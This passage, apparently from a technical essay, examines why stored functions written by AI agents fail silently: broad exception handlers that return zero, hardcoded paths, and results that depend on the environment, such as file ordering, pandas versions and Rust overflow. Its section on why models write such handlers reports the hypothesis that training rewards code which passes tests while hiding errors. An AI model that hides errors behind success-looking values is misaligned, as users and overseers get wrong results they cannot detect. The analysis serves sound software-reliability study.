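Other alterations left the correct answer available but made it harder to reach. For all eight models, the most harmful of these was adding rows explicitly marked as not real observations. The subtotals in the sales file would pose the same kind of problem. A model writing new code may notice the marks, but a stored function that doesn't check for them will include the rows every time.

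Decisions about which rows to keep can change the conclusion of an analysis. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) had models repeat an analysis of the same data ten times in each configuration. The resulting code nearly always had a valid structure, but it differed in how it sorted records, treated missing values and selected rows. The estimated effects varied in size and direction, though most were not statistically significant. If one of these programs were stored as a function, the same choices would apply every time it was reused.

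Mistakes with missing values can be hard to see in the output. In *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026), models prepared survey data for analysis. The scripts of the weakest model, Ministral 3 14B, ran without warnings and produced plausible columns. But they entered "1" instead of the correct code, "-1", for a group of people with no recorded income. Only a cell-by-cell comparison with the correct data revealed the mistakes. The data prepared by the best model, Gemma 4 31B, gave exactly the right results in all six follow-up regressions.

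### How common these faults are

Missing checks were already common in earlier model-written code. Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-Generated Code*, gave 230 Java tasks to four small models from 2024 and compared the code with human solutions. They collected the conditions in each program, such as a test that a list is not empty. If $U_A$ is the set of conditions in the model's code and $U_B$ the set in the human code, their robustness index works out as

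$$\mathrm{RRI}=\frac{|U_A|}{|U_B|}-1.$$

A negative index means that the model wrote fewer conditions than the human did. On average, 43.1% of the model-written programs that compiled had a negative index. Li and colleagues read 400 of these programs. About 90% of the problems they found were missing conditional checks, most often a check for null, Java's value for "no object".

The index is a crude measure because it counts every condition, including those that don't check the input. A missing null check also tends to cause a crash in Java, so the results are better evidence of careless input handling than of silent failure. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, so their failure rates are weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026.

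For reusable skills there is a much larger survey. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, ran 31 automatic checks on 138,133 public SKILL.md files. They found at least one defect in 91.8% of the files, but that number combines serious faults with trivial ones:

| Defect | Share of files | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance on when to use the skill | 52.3% | An agent may not find or choose it |
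| Heading repeats the skill's name | 44.3% | Formatting only |
| Too much code or too many examples in the main file | 37.0% | More text for the model to read |
| Fixed model names, platform-specific paths or tools, or commands for one operating system | 5.8% | The skill may not work in another setting |
| Credentials, personal file paths or instructions to skip safety checks | 5.8% | Security risk, and personal paths don't work on other computers |

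The figure closest to hardcoded details is therefore 5.8%, not 91.8%. It is an imperfect estimate because none of the checks covers a fixed date range, column name or threshold, so the survey would miss most of the literals that could make `monthly_revenue` wrong. On the other hand, Zhang and colleagues did not run the skills, and an agent may be able to adapt a path that appears in written instructions.

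Of the files explicitly labelled as AI-generated, 12.8% depended on a particular model, platform or operating system, compared with 4.6% of the other files. This doesn't prove that AI authorship caused the difference. Careless authors may be more likely to leave the label in, some platforms add it automatically, and many unlabelled files may also come from AI. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that many skills began as a conversation about one problem that someone then saved, which would explain the leftover paths and model names.

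Orlanski and colleagues looked more closely at how reusable code lets its users down. They selected 810 programs that agents had written with agent-made libraries. Each program had passed some tests and failed others, and was longer than an expert's solution. A model then identified the smallest change to the library that would have prevented the failed test, and did the same for the extra code. Three of its categories bear on fixed behaviour and preconditions:

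| Problem | Main cause of a failed test | Main cause of extra code |
|---|---|---|
| The library fixes a choice such as ordering, rounding or output format, with no parameter to change it | 104 | 215 |
| The library returns a wrong output for a legitimate input | 123 | 26 |
| The agent found the right function but missed a precondition, default or required setting | 188 | 19 |

Orlanski and colleagues classify fixed choices as "rigidity", along with functions that bundle several steps or can't represent the user's data. Rigidity was the main cause of 139 failed tests and 284 cases of extra code. Agents may often have noticed that a function did not fit and written their own code around it, which is wasteful but safer than using the wrong result. Their "correctness" category includes the 123 wrong outputs and 8 cases where the library was too slow.

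Missed preconditions, defaults and settings were the most common cause of failed tests, at 23%. In these cases the agent found the part of the library that could do the job but used it incorrectly.

These counts depend on the judgement of one model, which examined each program once, and no human checked its findings. The model had to attribute every failure to the library, even when the agent using the library had made a logic error. A failed test can mean a crash or a wrong value, so the audit doesn't show how many failures were silent.

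## Caught errors that turn into ordinary-looking values

A missing file or a renamed column should stop `monthly_revenue` with an error, but the function's last two lines turn almost any error into the number 0.0.

When Python can't carry out a line of code, it raises an exception, which is a record of what went wrong and where. Python abandons the current function and passes the exception to the code that called it, then to that code's caller, and so on. If nothing catches the exception, the program stops and prints an error message. An `except` block, like the one in `monthly_revenue`, catches exceptions from the `try` block above it.

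Exceptions have types. A missing file causes a `FileNotFoundError`, and a missing column causes a `KeyError`. A handler can be narrow, such as `except FileNotFoundError`, which catches only that type, or broad, such as `except Exception`, which catches nearly every type.

Suppose that someone deletes `sales.csv` because the company has moved to a new file, and an agent then needs the revenue for March:

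1. The agent runs `monthly_revenue(3)`.
2. `pd.read_csv` tries to open the file. The operating system reports that the file does not exist, and Python raises a `FileNotFoundError` with the path in its message.
3. Python skips the lines that convert the dates, select the rows and add up the amounts.
4. The broad handler catches the exception.
5. The handler returns 0.0, and Python discards the exception along with its message.
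6. The agent receives 0.0 and reports that the company had no revenue in March.

Without the handler, the agent would have received an error message with the missing file's path and could have looked for the new one.

A broad handler also hides mistakes in the code itself. If an agent edits the function and types `row["amount"]` instead of `rows["amount"]`, Python raises an exception because `row` does not exist. The handler catches the exception, and the function returns 0.0 for every month.

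For a version of the function without a handler, let $R$ again be the set of inputs on which it runs to the end, and $S$ the silent failures among them. Adding a broad handler that returns the fallback value $v$ enlarges the set of silent failures to

$$S'=S\cup\{x\notin R : g(x)\neq v\}.$$

Every input that used to cause an error now causes a silent failure, unless the correct answer happens to be $v$.

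An admission test on the first task can't reveal this, because the file was there and Python never ran the line `return 0.0`. Agents' error handling often goes untested in ordinary software projects too. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Moran, 2026) examined 4,882 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared project) from five coding agents and measured which of the new lines the projects' tests ran. Error-handling code such as `try` and `except` blocks was the most consistently under-tested, with up to 81.0% of lines missed in Python and 86.0% in Java.

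### Other ways to hide an error

A function can hide an error without an `except` block. In Python, `rates["JPY"]` looks up the exchange rate for yen in a dictionary and raises a `KeyError` if there is no entry, while `rates.get("JPY", 1.0)` returns 1.0. If the yen rate is missing, a function that uses the second version to convert sales to dollars would count a sale of 10,000 yen as 10,000 dollars.

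Some handlers discard one row at a time:

```python
total = 0.0
for row in rows:
    try:
        total += float(row["amount"])
    except ValueError:
        continue
```

The handler catches only `ValueError`, and it may have been meant for the occasional blank cell. But `float` also raises a `ValueError` for the text "1,200.00", because of the comma. If a new version of the sales file has commas in amounts of 1,000 or more, the loop skips the largest sales. If those sales made up 90,000 of March's 120,000, the total would be 30,000. Pandas can also skip amounts this way without a visible handler. The setting `errors="coerce"` turns text that pandas can't read as a number into a missing value, which a later sum skips.

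Partial results can also look complete. Suppose a function downloads sales from a web service in pages of 100, and the fourth of four pages times out. If the error handler ends the loop and returns what it has, the caller gets a valid list of 300 sales with no sign that 100 are missing.

Sometimes the code does record the error, but where the caller may not see it. Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, gives an example of a function that logs a warning if it fails to save some data, then returns the status "ok". An agent that calls the function might see the warning if the log appears in its shell, but many programs send their logs to a file that the agent has no reason to open. Another function that calls this one would receive only the "ok".

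### Why zero is a poor fallback value

If a function catches an error and returns a fallback value that could also be a correct result, nobody can tell from the result alone whether the function failed. Using a fallback value that could never be a correct result avoids this, because a caller can detect the failure by comparing the result with that value.

Zero is in $V$ for `monthly_revenue` because a company can have a month without sales. An empty list is in $V$ for most searches. If a function that looks for unpaid invoices can't reach the database and returns an empty list, the result is the same as if it had found every invoice paid. Later code usually accepts an empty list too. A loop over it does nothing, and Python's `all` function, which tests whether every item in a list meets a condition, returns `True` for it.

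A value outside $V$ is better, but some are easy to lose in later calculations. Suppose the correct revenue was 100,000 for January, 110,000 for February and 120,000 for March, a total of 330,000. An agent adds the three months, but the drive that holds the sales file disconnects during the call for March.

| Value returned for March | Result of adding the three months |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | 210,000 |
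| −1 | 209,999 |
| NaN ("not a number", a special value for undefined results) | NaN with ordinary addition, but 210,000 if pandas adds up a column |
| `None` (Python's value for "nothing") | An error, because Python can't add `None` to a number |

Programmers have long used −1 to signal failure, but it helps only if the caller checks for it before doing arithmetic. It may also be in $V$, since refunds can make a month's revenue negative. `None` is safer here because a caller that forgets to check for it soon gets an error. Letting the original exception through is better still, since its message gives the cause.

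### How often models write broad handlers

The code AI assistants add to real projects regularly has weaknesses that automatic checkers can detect. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran such checkers before and after each of 302,600 AI-authored commits (saved sets of changes) from 6,299 public repositories. They found 484,366 problems that the commits had introduced, of which 89.3% were "code smells", weaknesses that make code harder to maintain. Broad handlers usually count as code smells, but so do many other weaknesses, so these figures don't show how common broad handlers are.

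Only 7.5% to 14.8% of commits introduced any problem, depending on the assistant, but 22.7% of the problems that Liu and colleagues tracked were still present in the latest version of the project. These numbers don't show whether people would have introduced fewer problems in the same projects.

Parris compared AI and human code using a scanner that looks for 15 patterns that can hide a failure, including broad exception handling, returning success after a failure, and using `None` for both "no data" and "error". The scanner reported 0.435 high-severity findings per file in 955 files attributed to AI, and 0.242 in 955 files by humans. The rate was higher for AI in all three programming languages tested.

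The difference is about one extra finding per five files. Parris designed the patterns to test his own theory that AI code fails quietly. Some of the findings may be code that handles an error correctly rather than bugs. The AI and human files also came from different repositories, so differences between the projects may explain part of the gap. The result makes it likely that AI code contains more of these patterns than human code, but gives only a rough idea of how many more.

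Parris also had a language model look for the same patterns, and the model reported one finding for every 44 from the scanner. Either the model missed many cases or the scanner raised many false alarms. If the model missed many cases, asking a model to review a function before storing it would be a weak defence against hidden errors.

### Why models write them

The most popular explanation is that training rewards code that doesn't crash. Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes code, a test scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose that a program hits an error in a share $q$ of its test runs, and that it passes a share $a$ of the other runs. Without a handler, it passes $(1-q)a$ of all runs. With a handler that returns a fallback value, it also passes some of the runs with errors. If $b$ is the share of those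 runs in which the test accepts the fallback value, the pass rate becomes

$$(1-q)a+qb.$$

The handler adds $qb$ to the pass rate, which is never negative. The gain is positive when some tests check only that the program finishes or returns the right type of value, or when the expected answer happens to be 0 or an empty list. If tests that require an exception make up a share $c$ of the runs with errors, and a program without a handler passes them, the handler changes the pass rate by $q(b-c)$, which is negative only when $c > b$.

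The argument shows that a training process could favour broad handlers, but not that it did. AI companies don't publish most of the tests they train on, so outsiders can't estimate $b$ and $c$. Parris's similar explanation, the "Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis", also covers training on human ratings, since people may penalise a crash more than a subtly wrong result. His comparison of AI and human files doesn't isolate the effect of rewards, so it can't confirm the hypothesis. A better test would compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

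Much of the other support is anecdotal. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) wrote on X that models were "mortally terrified of exceptions" and suspected that reinforcement learning was the cause. hapticpaper's *AI coding assistants are getting worse* (2026) summarises a related complaint by Jamie Twiss, published in IEEE Spectrum in January 2026. Twiss asked several versions of ChatGPT to fix code that referred to a column missing from a table. No change to the code could supply the missing data. Older models tended to point out the missing column or add checks. Twiss argues that coding assistants have since become less likely to fail obviously and more likely to write code that runs without errors but is subtly wrong. This was one user's small test, and it doesn't show what changed in training.

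Models may also have copied broad handlers from their training data. *How Propense Are Large Language Models at Producing Code Smells?* (2024) tested two small models, CodeLlama 7B and Mistral 7B, and found that catching overly general exceptions was among the five flaws they were most likely to reproduce. The paper suggests that flawed public code in the training data is the cause. But the test used snippets that already contained the flaw, so it doesn't show how often the models would introduce it themselves. Copying also doesn't easily explain why Parris found more of these patterns in AI code than in human code, unless the models learned from worse code than the human files in his sample.

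A third possibility is that models lack information about the rest of the program. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, often raised Java's general `Exception` instead of a specific type. Choosing a specific type may require knowing how the whole application handles errors. A general exception still signals the failure, but a caller that wants to handle it has to use a broad handler.

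### What the official guidance recommends

The companies that make the models give conflicting guidance on error handling. Anthropic's *Skill authoring best practices*, a guide for people and agents who write skills, recommends that scripts handle errors themselves instead of leaving them to Claude. This advice is in the section "Solve, don't defer" ("Solve, don't punt" in earlier copies). The section's bad example is a function that just opens a file and returns the contents, so any error goes to Claude.

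The good example catches two specific errors: a missing file and a lack of permission to read the file. In both cases, the function prints a message and returns an empty string. If the file is missing, it also creates an empty file in its place.

This is better than `monthly_revenue` because the handlers are narrow and Claude may see the printed message. But the message is easy to lose. The same guide shows Claude running a script with its output redirected to a file, which would also capture any printed message. Another function that calls the example receives only the empty string.

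Creating the file makes later calls worse, because the file now exists and the function reads it successfully, returning an empty string with no message. That could be the right behaviour for a file of optional notes, but a missing sales file would from then on look like a record of no sales.

The guide favours scripts partly because they are more reliable than code Claude writes afresh, and a script that recovers from a routine problem saves Claude a step. But Anthropic also asks for "explicit and helpful" error handling, and recommends that validation scripts print specific messages, such as the name of a missing form field and the fields that exist. A function that follows the example will hide some errors that this advice would expose.

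OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* recommends the opposite of the file example. Its suggested prompt for coding agents forbids broad error handlers, silent defaults and "success-shaped fallbacks", and tells the agent to pass errors on or make them visible. It also forbids returning early on invalid input without logging or notification, but a stored function could satisfy that rule by writing to a log that the calling agent never sees.

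Guidance probably didn't create the habit, because the small models of 2024 reproduced broad handlers before either text could have influenced them. But guidance can reinforce or weaken the habit in new functions. OpenAI included the rule, which suggests that its developers had seen the problem, although the document doesn't report how much the rule helps.

### The ensureFlint repair

*Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks* (Shi, Yuan and Liu, 2026) describes a Minecraft agent whose stored functions call one another. When a task fails, a language model reviews the functions involved and proposes repairs.

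One stored function, `ensureFlint`, obtains flint by mining gravel. Its original code used `mineBlock`, a mining function supplied by the system, if that was available. Otherwise it tried to walk to the gravel and dig directly. If it couldn't find a path, it posted the error in the game's chat and tried to dig anyway.

The runs produced messages such as "Path to gravel failed", and the function failed inconsistently. The model's feedback was to "fail loudly rather than naive fallback", with an urgency of 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. The new version no longer digs manually. If `mineBlock` is missing, it raises an error that names `mineBlock`, and if mining fails, it passes the error to its caller. The repair also widened the search for gravel from 32 blocks to 48.

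Shi, Yuan and Liu report that the function then behaved consistently and that the agent could reliably make a new plan after a failure. They chose the case as an illustration and give no success rates from before and after the fallback was removed, so the benefit of removing it is unclear. The case does show that a model can recognise a harmful fallback when it sees evidence of one. Here, the old code had posted its errors in the chat, but `monthly_revenue` leaves no such evidence.

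A second repair dealt with a partial result. The function `ensureFuel` was supposed to collect a given amount of fuel for smelting iron, but it returned as soon as it had any. The function that called it then continued without enough fuel. The new `ensureFuel` counts the fuel and raises an error if there is too little, and the caller also checks the amount.

But the system did not learn a general rule against fallbacks. The repaired code for a third function, `openChestAndRetrieve`, contained a helper that tries to list the items in a chest and can return an empty list if an error occurs. The main function would then treat the item as missing, post a message that there was no space or no such item, and continue.

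### When a fallback is justified

Catching an exception is often the right thing to do. *Exceptional Behaviors* (2026) measured how often functions in Python projects raised exceptions while running. In one function from Pylint, a code checker, 2,729 of 2,731 calls raised a `KeyError`. In DateUtil, a library for reading dates, the function `weekday` raised a `KeyError` in 83% of calls, and `month` did so in 75%. Both DateUtil functions look up a word to see whether it names a day or a month. The `KeyError` is a normal result that means it doesn't, and the handler catches only that type of exception.

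A fallback value is also reasonable when the missing value is optional and the result records that the function used a fallback. Suppose that a sales report includes the average revenue of similar companies, which comes from a website:

```python
def revenue_report(month):
    report = {"revenue": monthly_revenue(month), "warnings": []}
    try:
        report["industry_average"] = fetch_industry_average(month)
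    except TimeoutError:
        report["industry_average"] = None
        report["warnings"].append("No industry average: website timed out")
    return report
```

If the website times out, the report is still useful without the comparison. The returned value includes the warning, so any agent or function that uses the report receives it. An unexpected error, such as a mistake in the code that reads the website, still stops the function.

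The company's own revenue is not optional in this report. The simplest repair to `monthly_revenue` is therefore to delete the `try` and `except` lines and keep the rest:

```python
def monthly_revenue(month):
    df = pd.read_csv("/workspace/data/sales.csv")
    df["date"] = pd.to_datetime(df["date"])
    rows = df[df["date"].dt.month == month]
    return rows["amount"].sum()
```

A missing file or column now causes an error. The function can still return 0 if the file has no rows for the month, either because there were no sales or because nobody has entered them yet. It also still mixes up years.

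Stopping at the first error can be too strict for large jobs. If 3 of 10,000 rows are unreadable, a total of the other 9,997 may be good enough for a rough chart but not for a tax return. A function that adds up the readable rows can return the number of rows it skipped along with the total, so the caller can decide whether the total is usable.

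## The same code giving different results on another machine

Even a function that hides no errors can return different results for the same input. The operating system, the installed version of pandas, the computer's time zone and the web services it contacts can all change the result. A function's environment is everything outside its code and input that affects what it returns.

Let $f(x,e)$ be the result of running the function on input $x$ in environment $e$. An admission test that runs in environment $e_0$ checks at most whether

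$$f(x_0,e_0)=g(x_0).$$

A later call with the same input can still go wrong, because $f(x_0,e_1)$ may differ from $f(x_0,e_0)$. Testing more inputs doesn't reveal this if every test runs in $e_0$.

### The Willoughby–Hoye scripts

The best-known example comes from chemistry, in code written by people rather than AI agents. Chemists often work out a molecule's structure by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which gives a number called a chemical shift for each atom it detects. They then calculate the shifts each candidate structure should have and look for the closest match. In 2014, Patrick Willoughby, Matthew Jansma and Thomas Hoye published a guide to these calculations, with Python scripts that automate part of the work.

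A flexible molecule can take several shapes, called conformers, and the measured shift is an average over them. Conformers with lower energy are more common, so they count for more. If conformer $i$ has energy $E_i$ and shift $\delta_i$, the average is

$$\delta=\sum_i p_i\,\delta_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{e^{-E_i/RT}}{\sum_j e^{-E_j/RT}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature and $R$ is the gas constant. The energies and the shifts come from separate output files, so each conformer has two files. Willoughby's *nmr-data_compilation.py*, the script that combines them, works as follows:

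1. Python's `glob` function lists all the output files in the folder, in whatever order the operating system supplies them.
2. The script puts files with "freq-" in their names, which contain the energies, into one list. It puts files with "nmr-" in their names, which contain the shifts, into another.
3. It calculates the weight $p_i$ of each conformer from the first list.
4. It attaches the shifts from the first NMR file to the first energy, the shifts from the second NMR file to the second energy, and so on.
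5. It multiplies the shifts by the weights and adds them up.

Step 4 is correct only if both lists have the conformers in the same order. Alphabetical order works, even though it puts conformer 10 before conformer 2, because it does so in both lists. But if the computer lists the energy files as 1, 2 and the NMR files as 2, 1, each conformer gets the other's shifts.

Suppose conformer 1 has a shift of 44 parts per million (ppm), and conformer 2 has a shift of 40 ppm and an energy 1 kilocalorie per mole higher. At the script's temperature of 298 kelvin, the weights are about 0.84 and 0.16. The correct average is 43.4 ppm, but the mismatched lists give 40.6 ppm.

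The script reads each conformer's number from the file name but never uses it to match the files. It prints a message that the weighting was successful, and its detailed tables list the shifts under the energy file's name, even when the shifts belong to another conformer.

Yuheng Luo, a graduate student at the University of Hawai'i at Mānoa, came across the problem in the summer of 2019, according to Vice's *A Code Glitch May Have Caused Errors In More Than 100 Published Studies*. Luo was checking calculations for compounds that Philip Williams's group had extracted from cyanobacteria, and his results did not match the group's earlier ones. Other students ran the script on their own computers and got different answers on different operating systems. Computing's *Programming error in a particular set of Python scripts...* gives the values:

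| Operating system | Result |
|---|---|
| Windows 10 | 173.2 (correct) |
| macOS Mavericks | 173.2 (correct) |
| macOS Mojave | 172.7 |
| Ubuntu 16 (a version of Linux) | 172.4 |

Mavericks and Mojave are versions of the same operating system, so a chemist could have got a different answer after a routine upgrade. Willoughby said the scripts had worked six years earlier because the operating system did the sorting.

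Rui Sun, who supervised Luo, corrected the code. ChemistryViews reports that the new version sorts the files and alerts the user to potential problems. The Hawai'i team told the original authors about the problem in late July and published the correction in October 2019.

By then, 158 studies had cited the 2014 guide. Many may be unaffected. Some cited the guide without using the script, as one chemist told Vice he had done. Others may have run it on a computer that listed the files in a suitable order, or on a rigid molecule with only one conformer. A wrong shift doesn't always lead to a wrong structure, because the right candidate may still match best. The error in the Hawai'i case was under 1 ppm, but Chemistry World points out that it could be much larger for other molecules. Readers usually can't tell which papers are affected, because chemists seldom report which operating system they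 used.

Bucher (2019), in *Deterministic globbing*, then proposed to Python's developers that `glob` always sort its results. Another developer, Nathaniel Smith, supported the change because the chemists had tested their code, and it would have worked everywhere if `glob` had been consistent. He measured a slowdown of about 4% in the worst case. Raymond Hettinger objected that sorting would only hide the weakness, because adding, removing or renaming a file could still break the script. Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, rejected the proposal.

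Hettinger was right about this script. If the energy file for conformer 3 and the NMR file for conformer 5 are missing, the sorted lists still have the same length, but the script pairs the energy of conformer 4 with the shifts of conformer 3. Matching the files by conformer number would prevent that. Smith was also right, because sorting would have prevented the errors the Hawai'i team found.

An agent could easily make the same mistake. Suppose that it tries to avoid a fixed file path in `monthly_revenue` by choosing the latest sales file:

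```python
latest = glob.glob("/workspace/data/sales_*.csv")[-1]
```

The function takes the last file in the list. On a computer that lists files alphabetically, the last file is `sales_2026.csv`, and the function returns 150,000 for March. On another computer the last file may be `sales_2025.csv`, in which case the function returns 120,000.

### Day-first dates

The line in `monthly_revenue` that converts text to dates can also give different results on different machines:

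```python
df["date"] = pd.to_datetime(df["date"])
```

The original file has US dates, with the month first. Suppose the company switches to accounting software that writes the day first. A sale of 10,000 on 3 April is then dated 03/04/2026, and a sale of 20,000 on 13 April is dated 13/04/2026. The correct revenue for April is 30,000.

Before version 2.0, pandas interpreted each date separately and tried the month first, so it would read 03/04/2026 as 4 March. Because there is no month 13, it would switch to day-first order for 13/04/2026 and correctly read it as 13 April. The function would return 20,000.

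*PDEP-4* (Gorelli, 2022), a proposal to change this behaviour, gives a similar example in which pandas switched formats without warning on dates that included a time of day. For plain dates, the documentation for older versions of pandas describes a warning when a date such as 31-12-2021 doesn't fit the expected order. An agent might see that warning in its shell, but the function would still return 20,000.

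Since version 2.0, pandas has chosen one format from the first date in the column and applied it to all the others. If 03/04/2026 comes first, pandas chooses month-first order and raises an error at 13/04/2026. The `except` block in the original `monthly_revenue` catches the error and returns 0.0. The results for April therefore depend on both the version and the order of the rows:

| Dates in the file, in order | Correct revenue | Before pandas 2.0 | pandas 2.0 and later |
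|---|---|---|---|
| 03/04/2026, 13/04/2026 | 30,000 | 20,000 | Error, which becomes 0.0 |
| 13/04/2026, 03/04/2026 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| 03/04/2026 only | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, both versions read the only sale as 4 March. No date in the file contradicts that reading, so there is no error, and removing the `except` block would not help.

The old behaviour can be especially hard to notice in a file that covers a whole year. The total for April would include sales from 13 to 30 April, which is 18 days. It would also include sales from the fourth of each month, which is 12 more days, because pandas would read 4 January, written as 04/01/2026, as 1 April. That makes 30 days, the same as a real April, so the total will look normal if sales are steady.

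Pandas lets the caller specify the date format, and `format="%d/%m/%Y"` gives the correct result for all three files. It also offers `format="mixed"`, which interprets each date separately, but the current documentation describes this option as risky. An agent that used it to get rid of the error would bring back the old result of 20,000.

### Later changes in pandas

A new version of a library can also change how it stores a value without changing what the value means. Pandas used to store dates read from text as counts of nanoseconds. Since version 3.0, released in January 2026, it has used microseconds by default, according to pandas' *What’s new in 3.0.0* (2026). Code that converts these dates to integers now gets numbers 1,000 times smaller. Most code is unaffected, including `monthly_revenue`, which uses only the month.

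For example, a stored function might calculate how long customers take to pay:

```python
days = (paid.astype("int64") - invoiced.astype("int64")) / 86_400_000_000_000
```

The last number is the number of nanoseconds in a day. If a customer pays after 30 days, the code returns 30 with pandas 2 and 0.03 with pandas 3. A function that uses this code to find invoices paid more than 30 days late would return an empty list, as if everyone paid on time.

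Pandas has twice changed the integer it returns for a date created from a number. Code that converts 60 seconds to a date and then to an integer returns 60,000,000,000 in pandas 2, 60 in version 3.0, and 60,000,000 in version 3.1. Pandas' *What's new in 3.1.0* (2026) describes the second change, which came out in October 2026.

The same release notes describe a problem in numexpr, an optional package that pandas can use to speed up arithmetic. On large tables, some builds of numexpr 2.14.1 intermittently returned wrong results, such as a column of zeros, without raising an error. This could affect a function whose code never mentions numexpr, and an admission test on a small table would miss it. Pandas 3.1 no longer uses that version of numexpr for arithmetic.

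Upgrading a library can also replace a silent wrong result with an error. Before version 3.1, pandas ignored the "PM" in the duration "3:25:00 PM" and read it as three hours and 25 minutes. It now raises an error. Keeping an old version of a library avoids unexpected changes in behavior, but it also keeps bugs that later versions have fixed.

In *A Cautionary Tale* (2019), computational astrophysicist Paul Edmon advises researchers to retest their code whenever they upgrade it or move to a new platform. An admission test that runs only when an agent stores a function doesn't recheck the function after these changes.

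### Debug and release builds

In some programming languages, even the way a programmer builds a program can change its result. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a program that a computer can run, has a debug mode for development and a release mode that produces faster programs. By default, a debug build stops with an error if an integer calculation overflows, meaning the result is too large for its type. A release build doesn't check, and the number wraps around to the start of its range.

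Suppose that a Rust function adds up sales in cents and stores the total as an unsigned 32-bit integer, which can't exceed 4,294,967,295. If a large company sells goods worth 43 million dollars, the correct total is 4,300,000,000 cents. The debug build stops with an error. The release build returns

$$4{,}300{,}000{,}000-2^{32}=5{,}032{,}704,$$

or 50,327.04 dollars. An agent that tests the debug build on a small file and then stores the release build will never see the error.

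Daniel Vaughan's *Unreliable in Practice* discusses a study by Nogueira, Vieira and Campos of 86,726 model-written programs that failed to compile or stopped with an error. Overflow caused 44.0% of the runtime errors in Rust, but only 4.0% to 5.6% in C, C++ and Java. Vaughan attributes the difference to Rust reporting overflows that often go unreported in the other languages. That is plausible, but the study included only programs with visible errors, so it can't show how many overflows were silent.

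### Folders, regional settings and outside services

Many other parts of the environment can change a result without causing an error:

| Part of the environment | What the code does | First result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working directory, the folder in which a program runs | Reads `data/sales.csv` | The right project's sales | Another project's sales, from a file with the same name |
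| Locale, the language and regional settings | Converts the text "1.234" to a number using these settings | 1.234 with US settings | 1,234 with German settings |
| Time zone | Finds the local month of a sale at 02:00 UTC on 1 April | April in London | March in New York |
| Web service | Gets an exchange rate from a fixed address | 1.10 dollars per euro | 0.91 euros per dollar, after the provider reverses the rate |

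A function would correctly convert 10,000 euros to 11,000 dollars with the first exchange rate, but would return 9,100 after the change. Rerunning it on the original machine would not reveal the cause, because that machine would also get the new rate.

Developers can avoid many differences between machines by using a container, a package that holds a program together with its libraries and much of its operating system. But a container can't keep an outside service from changing, and many projects don't use one. *An Empirical Analysis of Cross-OS Portability Issues in Python Projects* (Silva, Farahat and d'Amorim, 2026) reports that only 19.9% of the 2,042 projects examined had files for setting up a container.

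### How common these failures are

Silva and colleagues ran the tests of 500 Python projects on Linux, macOS and Windows. In 56 projects (11.2%), at least one test gave a different outcome depending on the operating system. These projects had 440,728 tests, of which 2.2% were affected.

Many of these failures produced visible errors, such as when code called functions that don't exist on Windows. Silva and colleagues sorted the causes into 24 types and found that 15 of them produce a distinctive error message. The other nine can produce a general error, such as a missing file, or no error at all. The researchers could find only differences that the projects' own tests checked for, so they may have missed many silent failures.

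Models did not reliably spot such problems by reading the code. The researchers showed three models 90 pieces of code, 30 of which would not work properly on at least one operating system. The most accurate model, Grok 4 Fast, classified 79% correctly but missed 12 of the 30. The other two scored 40% and 56%, worse than the 67% they would have got by calling all the code portable. All three models were fairly small or old, and newer ones may do better.

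The closest evidence for agents comes from *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026), in which Dong, Gao and colleagues studied skills, meaning written instructions that sometimes come with scripts. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same task with different skills or none. They blamed a skill for a failure only if the agent failed with it and succeeded either without a skill or with a similar one. After removing doubtful cases and duplicates, they had 125 failures. The agent's behaviour also varies by chance, so skills may not have caused all of them.

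| Main problem | Failures |
|---|---|
| The agent did part of the task wrongly, left it out or ran out of time | 86 |
| The agent put its work in the wrong place | 24 |
| The agent's environment did not match the evaluator's | 13 |
| The skill did not suit the task | 2 |

Environment mismatches accounted for 13 of the failures (10.4%). Five were loud, because a package or program that the skill relied on failed to install, load or run. In the other eight, the agent checked its work in a different environment from the one used for the evaluation, so the check could pass even though the work would fail in the evaluation.

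In one of these eight cases, the agent had to add a file to openpyxl, a Python library for Excel spreadsheets, but the project's copy was too old for the installed version of Python. The agent installed a newer copy elsewhere and tested its file with that. The evaluator used the project's copy, and the tests failed. In a successful run with a different setup, the agent repaired the old copy instead.

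The agent saw no problem in its own environment, but anyone who used the file in the project would probably get an error. The eight cases are therefore evidence that an agent's own test can mislead it, but they aren't evidence that the finished code returned believable wrong values. Dong and colleagues also started both runs in each comparison from the same environment, so their figures don't measure how often a skill or stored function stops working after an upgrade or a move to another machine.

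## Why a wrong value is harder to notice than a crash

Suppose that the sales file is missing when an agent runs the version of `monthly_revenue` without an exception handler. Python stops and prints a traceback, a list of the calls that led to the error. In shortened form, it might look like this:

```
File "report.py", line 3, in <module>
    march = monthly_revenue(3)
File "library/revenue.py", line 5, in monthly_revenue
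    df = pd.read_csv("/workspace/data/sales.csv")
FileNotFoundError: No such file or directory: '/workspace/data/sales.csv'
```

The error message shows the agent that the call failed, which line failed and which file was missing. The error occurs before `march` receives a value, so later code can't use a wrong result and the agent can't accidentally put one in a report.

Now suppose the file holds sales from both 2025 and 2026, and the function returns 270,000 instead of 150,000. The agent sees only a number, so it has to suspect that the number is wrong, trace the problem to the function, and find another way to the right answer. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) call these steps failure detection, fault assignment and recovery planning. An explicit error message can give the agent the information it needs for all three.

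Bayes' rule shows how much a returned value $v$ should change the agent's trust in the function:

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid v)}{P(\text{right}\mid v)}=\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})}\times\frac{P(v\mid\text{wrong})}{P(v\mid\text{right})}$$

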